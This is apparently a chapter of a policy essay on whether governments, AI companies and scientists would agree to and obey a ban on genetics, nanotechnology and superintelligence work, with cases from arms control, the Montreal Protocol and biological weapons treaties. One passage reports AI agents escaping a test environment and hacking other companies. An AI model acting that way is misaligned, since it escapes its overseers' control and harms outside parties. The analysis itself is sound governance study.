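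Autonomous weapons are valuable to armies. A drone that can find its target without a radio link keeps working when the enemy jams the signal, and commanders can use many such drones without training a pilot for each. The Red Cross has asked for a fairly narrow ban, covering unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. The main military powers have not agreed even to that. In 2018, China supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them. A government with that policy avoids being left behind if the ban collapses. Joy's relinquishment would also ban development, so governments would lose that protection.

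Supporters of a treaty could get around the consensus rule by using majority votes or by negotiating a treaty among themselves outside the convention. Neither route would bind countries that refused to join. The 163 votes in New York show that most governments want rules, but the countries that make the most advanced weapons could still develop them.

### The United States and China on AI

A ban on superintelligence would depend on the United States and China more than on any other governments. In May 2026 China confirmed that President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed to official talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). At their summit in Washington that September, they agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs at the meeting,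 though analysts thought its new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. The White House also announced a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, according to Yeni Safak's *US and China reach $30B tariff consensus*. The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence", so the title doesn't mean that the two countries are negotiating over AI far beyond human ability.

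In a speech in New York on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out plans for the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before their release and for keeping human judgment in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which reported the speech, added that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

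Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is more general. It reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that the technology always remains under human control, but it mentions no military agreement. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no other written statement released after the talks mentions one either. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. For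 instance, they have not yet defined a "major" military action.

The understanding had a precedent in November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers more decisions, but in both cases the two countries promised to keep people in charge of the technology, which neither had much reason to refuse. Neither promise restricts how powerful a system either country may develop, nor does the incident channel or the exchange of testing methods.

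Both governments are also still competing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in foreign data centres. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent argues that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He also thinks China is probably many years behind in building its own supply of chips. A government that believes this has little reason to trade its lead for mutual restraint. China would also have reason to refuse a halt, since stopping now would keep it in second place. The Soviet Union objected to Baruch's plan on similar grounds, although the Americans already had the bomb in 1946 and nobody has yet built superintelligence.

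Trump has gone further than Bessent. VOA quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which he called "almost completely good", though he said people have to watch its bad elements. China has been friendlier to international rules. In 2025 it proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, but the organisation was meant to promote development as well as govern it. In the game, Trump's remarks imply a payoff for developing alone that is closer to 4 than to 2.

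Some influential Americans disagree with him. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay saying it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, shared the essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She is one of 535 legislators, and neither she nor Wang speaks for the administration. Trump and Xi are next due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

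### Conditions for agreement

The great powers accepted binding limits when they thought they had little to lose. The United States had already renounced biological weapons before it signed the convention against them, and armies could do without blinding lasers. When a technology seemed likely to decide wars, the great powers rejected limits, as with autonomous weapons, or accepted them only for other countries, as with the non-proliferation treaty. Even powers that signed didn't always comply. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after joining the convention.

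A ban also needed a narrow target for governments to agree to it, but that wasn't enough. Everybody in the cloning negotiations opposed cloning babies, but the talks collapsed over research that some countries wanted to keep. The proposals on autonomous weapons would leave most military uses of AI alone, but the leading arms producers still rejected binding rules.

If a substitute exists, commercial value is less of an obstacle than More and Hughes suggest. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerator and spray-can gases that were destroying the ozone layer. They later agreed to phase the gases out, and every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol. Chemical companies could sell alternatives, and from 1990 richer countries paid into a fund to help poorer ones switch. However, the gases had no military importance,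 so the protocol is a better precedent for giving up a profitable product than for giving up a source of military power.

These are only a few cases, each with its own causes, but they suggest different prospects for different parts of GNR. A ban on any of the three fields as a whole would fail on every count. A ban on autonomous nanotechnological replicators has a better chance, because Merkle's broadcast design would offer manufacturers a substitute and a machine that might consume its owner's territory is a poor weapon. A contagious organism is also a poor weapon if its makers could not protect their own people from it. Superintelligence is the hardest case. A ban on it can be narrow, but a government that expects the first country to build it to gain a decisive advantage will think it has a great deal to lose by stopping. That government would have a reason to agree only if it came to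 believe that even the builder would lose control, and it would still need enough confidence that its rival had stopped.

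## Whether companies and scientists would comply

Even if governments agreed on a ban, its success would depend on the companies and researchers who do the work. Joy thought companies did almost all the development of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He believed financial rewards and competition were driving them, much as the war had driven the physicists who built the atomic bomb. Kurzweil replied that giving up technological progress "would be economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations."

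Joy overstated companies' role in genetics, where universities and public institutes do much of the research, but his description fits advanced AI well. Kurzweil's phrase and the other objections based on cost don't fit a narrow ban well, since a rule against making viruses more contagious would cost a drug company little or nothing. The financial damage to a firm depends on how much of its expected profit comes from the banned work.

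### How a firm would weigh a ban

Suppose a firm expects to gain *G* from banned work if it isn't caught. The authorities catch it with probability *q*, in which case it loses the gain and pays a penalty *F*. On average, breaking the law is worth (1 − *q*)*G* − *qF*, so a firm that cares only about money will obey if *F* is at least *G*(1 − *q*)/*q*. If the gain is $10 billion, the penalty must be at least $10 billion when the authorities catch half of all violators, and at least $90 billion when they catch one in ten.

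The firm may also fear that its rivals will cheat. Suppose it sees a 30 per cent chance that a rival will continue in secret, which would cost the firm $20 billion in lost business unless it successfully did the same. This adds an expected $6 billion to the value of cheating. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, the penalty needed to deter the firm rises to $144 billion. The figures are invented, but they show why better inspection helps both by making a firm's own violation riskier and by giving it more reason to believe that its rivals are obeying.

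The firm should base its choice on what its assets can still earn, not on money it has already spent, because it cannot get that money back either way. An AI company's data centres could run permitted models, so they would keep some of their value under a ban on superintelligence. Debt makes compliance less likely, because a firm that will go bankrupt if it stops has little more to lose from a fine. A small start-up could not pay a $90 billion fine either, so the law would need personal penalties for its directors and researchers.

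Governments would share the losses from a ban, which might make them reluctant to enforce it. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), investors' hopes for AI support roughly 40 per cent of the US stock market.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Leading AI companies have said publicly that their technology could escape human control, so their conduct is a good test of whether firms will hold back from work they consider dangerous. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once promised to hold back regardless of what its competitors did. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains.

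Anthropic dropped this promise on 24 February 2026. The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company now promises to delay a highly capable model when it has a clear lead, but only while it thinks the lead is significant. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that all its competitors have contained the risk and it has not yet matched them. It doesn't promise to delay in a close race against less careful rivals, when a pause would harm it most.

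The argument is convenient for Anthropic, because it removed a limit on profitable work. The prisoner's dilemma also predicts this argument, with companies in place of governments. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive, who told *Time* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

A post by Anthropic (2026) gave another reason, which would also be a problem for a binding ban. The company had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the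 time they finish. Anthropic says it added safeguards as a precaution when it was unsure. A company less concerned about safety could use the same uncertainty to claim that it was obeying the law.

### The employees' letter and the training pauses

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but they did not ask anyone to stop yet.

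The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI also endorsed the letter in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording. The letter is therefore good evidence that people inside these companies want a way to slow everyone down together. It is much weaker evidence about whether employees would defy managers who wanted to continue.

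Both OpenAI and Anthropic have nevertheless interrupted some of their work. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two other companies. Axios reported that Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that the company also put off selling shares to the public in 2026 while it continued its safety work.

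Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay that also called for legislation. He said that no accident had prompted the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work, and that it may extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress. Anthropic also continued smaller-scale research, which will make up some of the lost time.

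Outsiders cannot confirm the length of the delay because, as Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the training begin. Its author still believes that the company postponed something, because the prospectus for its share sale mentioned a delay of more than a month and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement, so investors evidently did not regard six weeks as a serious loss, although index funds also had to buy the shares that day.

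Amodei announced a second restriction that gives a rough idea of how much more a company will accept when its rivals are bound too. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it to make future models more capable. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Amodei wants the law to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic could adopt the longer wait now, but it would fall further behind any competitor that did not.

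### The White House accord

Companies can also make promises together. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor what their models can do, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of the whole system. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called the accord morally binding, though it creates no new regulatory requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also doesn't give the companies a common auditor or a single method of testing.

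The companies met officials in early December and agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These steps would make a later law easier to enforce, because auditors would already know the companies' systems. But the accord doesn't limit how capable a model may be, so a company could comply fully and still build superintelligence.

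Under *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal published by GovAI, all developers would stop related research whenever one company's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, and would resume only after taking adequate precautions. In the wholly voluntary version, only public pressure would make developers comply.

### The difference between a pause and a ban

A company that pauses its own work decides when to stop, what to exempt and when to resume, and it still expects to sell the product. A binding ban would take away those choices and stop it from selling the product. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore weak evidence that either company would obey a ban. Their reluctance to stop while competitors continue is also weak evidence that they would resist one, because a ban would restrain their competitors too.

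Their proposals for legislation are more informative. Amodei would let regulators block the training or release of dangerous models, but he also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). He added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came closer to proposing a ban when they suggested shared limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. But a company could pass each limit after proving its safeguards, so this would be a moratorium with conditions for ending it.

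Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies could afford to comply with the rules and start-ups could not. It also reports that no new laws had followed in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay on the subject. If Sacks is right, the leading companies' support for regulation does not show that they would accept a ban. Expensive audits may protect them from smaller competitors, but a ban on superintelligence would stop them from building the product they are best placed to build.

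### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing means changing an embryo, egg or sperm so that later generations inherit the change. It attracts far less money than AI, so companies ought to find it easier to give up. In May 2025 the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine called for a ten-year international moratorium on it. They considered the technique unsafe and saw no medical need that justified it.

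The Alliance is a trade body whose members include companies that develop gene therapies for patients who have already been born. Those companies lose nothing from a moratorium on editing embryos. They may even benefit, since a scandal over injured babies could damage the reputation of all gene editing.

Other firms hoped to profit from the work that the societies wanted to stop. By the end of 2025, at least three American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics, Bootstrap Bio and Preventive, had announced an interest in editing embryos. Preventive, which had raised $30 million, said it would first find out whether the technique could be made safe. American law allowed companies to do that research. Since 2015 Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would begin a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but it has not outlawed privately funded laboratory work.

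A start-up could therefore develop the method in the United States and look abroad for the first patients. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Preventive had been looking for places that would allow embryo editing, including the United Arab Emirates. In a survey published in 2020, the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and her colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited pregnancies from edited embryos, and that none expressly permitted them. A company could still go ahead if it found one country with a weak law or no law against it.

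The professional societies' appeal could not bind these companies, because a start-up does not need a society's permission to raise money or hire biologists. A moratorium written into law in every country would be more effective. Demand is also limited, because most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have a clinic test their embryos and implant an unaffected one. But testing cannot help parents who want a trait that none of their embryos has.

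### Why chemical companies accepted the Montreal Protocol

The makers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) also resisted controls at first. In 1980 American producers and users formed a lobby against further regulation. Soon afterwards DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, cut back its search for alternatives because they would have cost more and customers had no reason to buy them. But in 1986 the company publicly backed international limits, and in March 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs.

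Better evidence of damage to the ozone layer was one reason. DuPont also had relatively little to lose, since CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue. Nobody would pay for a more expensive substitute while cheaper CFCs were legal, but a phase-out that applied to everyone would create a market for substitutes, and a large company with good chemists could expect to do well in it.

The Montreal Protocol also protected companies against rivals in countries that stayed out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year after it took effect in 1989. They later stopped exporting CFCs to non-members and restricted imports of products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A government that refused to join in the hope of attracting the industry would have cut its factories off from most of their customers. Barrett, the economist who described weakest-link problems,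 gives these restrictions much of the credit for the protocol's near-universal membership.

Some manufacturers still cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of the gases, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, although countries should have ended production by 2010. Another team traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again once the violation became public and the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers.

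GNR has only partial equivalents of these advantages. Merkle's broadcast design could replace autonomous replicators if anyone learns to build assemblers. AI companies could sell specialised systems instead of superintelligence, which would satisfy many customers but not an investor hoping for a machine that can do every job. Trade measures could work against AI developers in non-party countries, who depend on advanced chips from a few suppliers. Such measures would hardly affect embryo editing, because patients can travel and no government is likely to turn away their children at the border.

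### Trade secrets, oaths and whistleblowers

The Chemical Weapons Convention is an encouraging precedent for Joy's idea of protecting companies' intellectual property from inspectors. During some inspections, a company can cover equipment, put away papers and log off computers that have nothing to do with the search, and the inspectors must keep what they learn confidential. The American chemical industry's main trade association supported the treaty, but it also had a financial motive. It warned that American firms could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out and faced the treaty's trade restrictions.

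AI companies have more to lose from a leak. A model's abilities are stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers, and a thief who copies them has most of the product. Anthropic delayed training partly to protect its weights better. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei nevertheless wants every leading developer to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes have. So trade secrets need not rule out inspections, at least when a company knows that inspectors are visiting its rivals too.

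Joy's oath for scientists is less promising. He took the idea partly from Hans Bethe, a senior physicist on the Manhattan Project, who in 1995 called on all scientists to stop working on weapons of mass destruction, but India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons three years later. Doctors who break their profession's rules can lose their licence, but programmers and molecular biologists usually do not need one. An oath also cannot bind people who interpret it in their own favour. In 2018, He Jiankui published ethical principles for creating gene-edited babies in the same week that the world learned he had created the first ones.

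An employer can usually replace scientists who refuse. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project on grounds of conscience in 1944, and his colleagues finished the bomb without him. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage. Google let the contract expire, but other companies continued the work.

A refusal would matter more if it spread through all the leading companies at once, because few people know how to build the most advanced models. Axios reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. If enough of them left, they might delay a project for months or longer. But those who stayed would have more bargaining power, and the companies could keep them by paying them more.

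The whistleblowers Joy hoped for could lose a salary, a career and valuable shares, while everyone else would get most of the benefit of their reports. Laws can reduce these losses, as California's 2025 law on advanced AI does by protecting some employees who report catastrophic risks. Governments can also pay informants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in large cases, and a similar reward under a GNR ban could be worth more to an engineer than the shares.

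## Detecting secret work in genetics and nanotechnology

Penalties deter a laboratory only if it thinks the authorities may catch it, and a ban cannot rely on whistleblowers alone to expose secret work. Genetics has a record of such work, because governments outlawed biological weapons by treaty more than fifty years ago and the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's main sponsors, then broke it on an enormous scale. Nanotechnology has no comparable record, since nobody has yet built the machines that a ban would forbid.

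### The Soviet biological weapons programme

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons. The United States destroyed its stocks and ended its offensive programme but kept defensive research, such as work on vaccines. Joy attributed the decision to fear that others would copy the weapons. Nixon's advisers also considered them unreliable and thought a country with nuclear weapons did not need them. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. It had 189 members by 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025).

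The Biological Weapons Convention forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. A culture of bacteria can therefore be legal or illegal, depending on how much a laboratory has and why. The treaty provides no inspectors to check. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Western negotiators accepted a treaty without inspections partly because they expected the Soviet Union to refuse them. They also thought the weapons had so little military value that cheating would not matter much.

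The Soviet Union began greatly expanding its biological weapons programme at about the time it joined the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1973 its leaders approved Biopreparat, a new network of institutes and factories that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation and made some real medicines. Its scientists secretly used new genetic engineering methods to make disease agents more dangerous. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later said that about 60,000 people had worked on Soviet biological weapons, more than half of them for Biopreparat.

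Other countries had a strong clue in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government suspected the truth and raised the matter in 1980, but it could not send anyone to investigate, and some respected American scientists found the official explanation plausible. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible. American and Russian researchers then mapped where the victims had been, mostly in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

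By that time defectors had exposed the programme, which Biopreparat had kept secret for about 16 years. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 during a trip to France. He described a programme far larger than Western intelligence agencies had believed, and Alibek confirmed much of his account after moving to the United States in 1992.

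Even with Pasechnik's information, foreign officials struggled to prove the violation by inspecting sites. A British and American team visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and saw equipment that was hard to explain as civilian, but their hosts denied any violation. Yeltsin's government admitted the programme the following year and agreed to further visits. These ended within a few years, and the foreign teams never entered Russia's main military biological laboratories.

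Joy contrasted GNR with older biological and chemical weapons programmes, which "tended to require large-scale activities". The Soviet case makes this more worrying, because outsiders failed to identify even a programme with dozens of sites. But a large programme also has more people who might talk, and the Soviet Union was unusually good at stopping them because it censored its press and restricted foreign travel. A democracy would probably have found it harder to keep 60,000 people quiet. The Soviet Union also kept its biological weapons while the United States gave up its own, which is relevant to whether a ban that some countries evade is better than none.

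### The rejected protocol and the talks of 2026

In 1995 members of the convention began negotiating a protocol that would have added inspections. Governments would have declared their most relevant sites, such as high-containment laboratories and vaccine factories. Inspectors would have visited some of these at random, and could have investigated suspected violations at short notice. In July 2001 President George W. Bush's administration rejected the draft, arguing that the inspections would not catch cheats and would expose American companies' trade secrets and the country's defences against biological attack. Talks on verification have largely stalled since then, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy research institute.

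The United States rejected the protocol in 2001 but remained in the convention, and its delegates were still negotiating in Geneva in August 2026. Hughes mistakenly states that the Bush administration "withdrew the United States from the BWC" that year. The motives he gives, protecting trade secrets and the secrecy of biodefence, were for rejecting the protocol.

The correction affects Hughes's argument because the United States' conduct suggests that a government may accept a prohibition and still refuse the inspectors who would enforce it. A great power's withdrawal from the convention would have been evidence that governments do not stay in such bans. Hughes gives a better example of the reluctance to accept inspectors when he discusses the nuclear treaties of the early 1990s, in which neither the United States nor Russia would agree to "anytime, anywhere" inspections.

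The American doubts about catching cheats were reasonable, as the United Nations inspections in Iraq showed. From 1991, after the Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors there far greater powers than the protocol would have. Iraq denied having produced biological weapons and said its main production site, Al Hakam, was an animal feed factory. Inspectors visited the site but could not disprove this from what they saw. They made progress by comparing purchase records with legitimate needs, and found that Iraq had imported tonnes more of the nutrients for growing bacteria than its hospitals could have used. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents. It admitted filling weapons with them only after Hussein Kamel, who had overseen its weapons programmes, defected the following month. The inspections worked, but they took four years, and a GNR treaty would be unlikely to give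 its inspectors the powers that Iraq had to accept after its defeat.

The convention's members returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The United States had proposed a similar group the year before, according to a report at the time by CBW Events, a service that covers the meetings. The group's ninth session took place in August 2026. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, with five working days left. The United Nations' *Working Group on the strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention, 10th session* (2026) schedules those days for 7 to 11 December. The group's recommendations would then go to a review conference in 2027.

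The talks may be further from success than the percentage suggests. Every provisional agreement lapses if members do not accept the whole document, and because the group works by consensus, any one member can block it. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) notes that Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and that the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) adds that members still disagreed deeply over access to biotechnology, because some want to keep the right to refuse a sale. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference that created the group, remained optimistic but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding."

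Even if members adopted the whole draft, it would not create an inspectorate. It would set up one body to advise on science, another to promote cooperation, and a further working group to resume discussion of verification, which members failed to settle in 2001. A United Nations transcript records a proposed agenda for that group, covering prohibited activities, agents and their quantities, and equipment and means of delivery.

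In September 2025, President Trump told the United Nations that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" (Fluegel, 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*). The Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* replies that such a system could help members collect and compare information, but cannot create a verification regime they have not agreed to. For example, software might have detected Iraq's surplus of nutrients sooner than people did, but inspectors would still have had to obtain the import records it needed.

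### Why nobody has used challenge inspections

Unlike the biological treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has inspectors. They work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a permanent body in The Hague, and routinely visit sites that members have declared. By July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared.

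To find undeclared work, any member of the treaty can demand a short-notice search of any site in another member's territory, called a challenge inspection. The accused government has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's executive council can stop the search only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. These rules are close to what Joy's ban would need, but no government has requested a challenge inspection in almost thirty years.

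Governments have suspected violations without demanding a challenge inspection. In 2018 Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent in an attempt to kill the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury. It asked the OPCW to confirm what the substance was, but did not demand a search of any Russian laboratory. OPCW investigators also concluded that Syrian forces kept using chemical weapons after Syria joined the convention in 2013. Members responded with special missions and eventually suspended some of Syria's rights, but did not request a challenge inspection.

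An accusing government takes several risks. It may have to reveal how it learned of the site, and the accused government may retaliate with a challenge of its own. The accused government can also keep inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country, which gives it time to clean up. If the inspectors then find nothing, a guilty government can claim that they cleared it. A biological laboratory would benefit even more from the delay, since its staff could destroy a small culture in minutes.

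The possibility of a challenge may have deterred some violations, though nobody can measure how many. Even so, a GNR treaty should not depend on governments accusing one another. Random visits, like those in the rejected protocol, require no accusation, but they cover only the sites that a government has declared.

### How three private projects came to light

Treaty inspectors deal with governments, but Joy was at least as worried about small groups. Three private projects give some idea of how authorities learn about secret or unlicensed biology.

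Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, started trying to make biological weapons in 1990. Over the next few years its members tried several times to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo, without any known casualties. In the summer of 1993 neighbours complained of a foul smell from one of the sect's buildings. Officials took a sample but did not realise what it was. When scientists analysed the sample years later, they found a strain of anthrax that is harmless to people. The police uncovered the biological programme only after the sect had released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing at least 13 people. The programme had run for about five years, and it failed because of the sect's technical mistakes.

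He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who created the first gene-edited babies, avoided the authorities for more than two years. According to Chinese investigators, he put together a team in June 2016, began recruiting couples in March 2017 and used a forged ethics approval. Twin girls were born in the autumn of 2018. On 25 November a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* revealed the project after finding its documents in a public Chinese register of clinical trials. He Jiankui had submitted them himself and was about to announce his results. Several American scientists, including a Nobel laureate, had known of his plans or of the pregnancy months before. Some had advised him against it, but none went public, which casts doubt on Joy's hope for whistleblowers.

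The unlicensed laboratory in Reedley, a small city in California, was discovered by chance. In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, who enforced the city's building rules, noticed a garden hose coming out of a warehouse she believed was empty. Inside she found hundreds of mice, stocks of pregnancy and Covid-19 tests, and containers labelled with the names of dangerous diseases. The laboratory's operators seem to have been there for only a few months, but a related company had worked in nearby Fresno for several years. Prosecutors charged the man who ran the business with offences involving the tests. Investigators have not shown that anyone there was making a weapon.

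Harper found the laboratory because she was checking buildings. No federal agency had a duty to look for it, since the United States registers laboratories that hold certain listed pathogens but has no general licence for privately funded biological research. A law requiring every laboratory to register would let an official like Harper treat a missing registration as an offence without first identifying what was in the freezers, though it would not make a secretive laboratory register.

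Neither an inspector nor an agency set up to detect dangerous biology was the first to notice any of these three projects. The projects are also a biased sample, because the people behind them attracted attention. He Jiankui wanted fame, the sect committed mass murder with a different weapon, and the operators in Reedley were careless. A competent group that avoided attention would not appear in the record, so these cases cannot show how common such groups are.

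### The arithmetic of many laboratories

A ban has to prevent violations at every laboratory able to commit one, and a small risk at each can add up to a large one. Suppose every laboratory has the same chance, *p*, of committing an undetected violation in a given year. The chance that a laboratory gets through a year without one is then 1 − *p*. If each laboratory's conduct in each year is independent of the rest, the chance that *n* laboratories go *T* years without an undetected violation is (1 − *p*)^(*nT*).

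With *p* at 1 in 10,000 and *T* at ten years, the formula gives these results:

| Number of laboratories | Chance of no undetected violation in ten years |
|---|---|
| 10 | 99% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | less than 0.01% |

The figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the true value of *p*. An undetected violation also would not necessarily cause a catastrophe, because the violators may fail, as Aum Shinrikyo did.

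Better detection would lower *p*, the chance that a laboratory attempts a violation multiplied by the chance that the authorities miss it. If 1 laboratory in 1,000 attempts a violation each year and the authorities miss 1 attempt in 10, *p* is 1 in 10,000, and the chance of ten years without an undetected violation among 1,000 laboratories is 37 per cent. If the authorities missed only 1 attempt in 100, that chance would rise to 90 per cent. Raising it to 99 per cent would require a *p* of about 1 in a million.

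Governments could also reduce *n*. About 50 laboratories worldwide operated at the highest level of biological containment in 2023. If only these could do the forbidden work, the chance of ten clean years would be 95 per cent. But *n* must include every laboratory with the skill and equipment to break the ban, even if it has no licence or proper safety precautions. In genetics that number is already large, and it grows as equipment becomes cheaper.

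Laboratories in one country may not be independent, because they share the same police, inspectors and laws. When enforcement fails, it may fail at many of them together. Suppose there is a 9 in 10 chance that enforcement works perfectly everywhere, so that *p* is zero, and a 1 in 10 chance that it works badly and *p* is 1 in 1,000. The average value of *p* is still 1 in 10,000, but 1,000 laboratories now have a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without an undetected violation, instead of 37 per cent. In the bad case, however, the expected number of undetected violations is ten, compared with one if the laboratories were independent.

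One violation can also lead to others. If one group succeeds and others learn how, *p* rises for every group that could copy it. A government programme fits the formula even less well. Biopreparat's institutes, for example, all broke the convention because of the same decision in Moscow. The calculation is therefore most useful for private laboratories acting separately, and of little use for predicting whether a government will cheat.

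### Watching purchases, money and publications

Visiting thousands of laboratories often enough to catch a secret project would be very expensive. Authorities could instead watch for what such a project needs from outside or leaves behind.

One possible way to detect secret work is to track equipment sales. Since 1985 the Australia Group, a group of countries, has coordinated controls on exports that could help make chemical weapons, and it later added biological materials and equipment. Its members can refuse a suspicious foreign order or ask who the final user will be. But a vessel for growing dangerous bacteria can also produce vaccines or food ingredients. In a secret test in 1999 and 2000, the US Defense Department had a small plant built in Nevada from commercially available equipment, and the plant produced a harmless relative of anthrax. Purchase records are more informative when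 officials can compare them with what a buyer legitimately needs, as in Iraq, but a small laboratory may buy too little to stand out.

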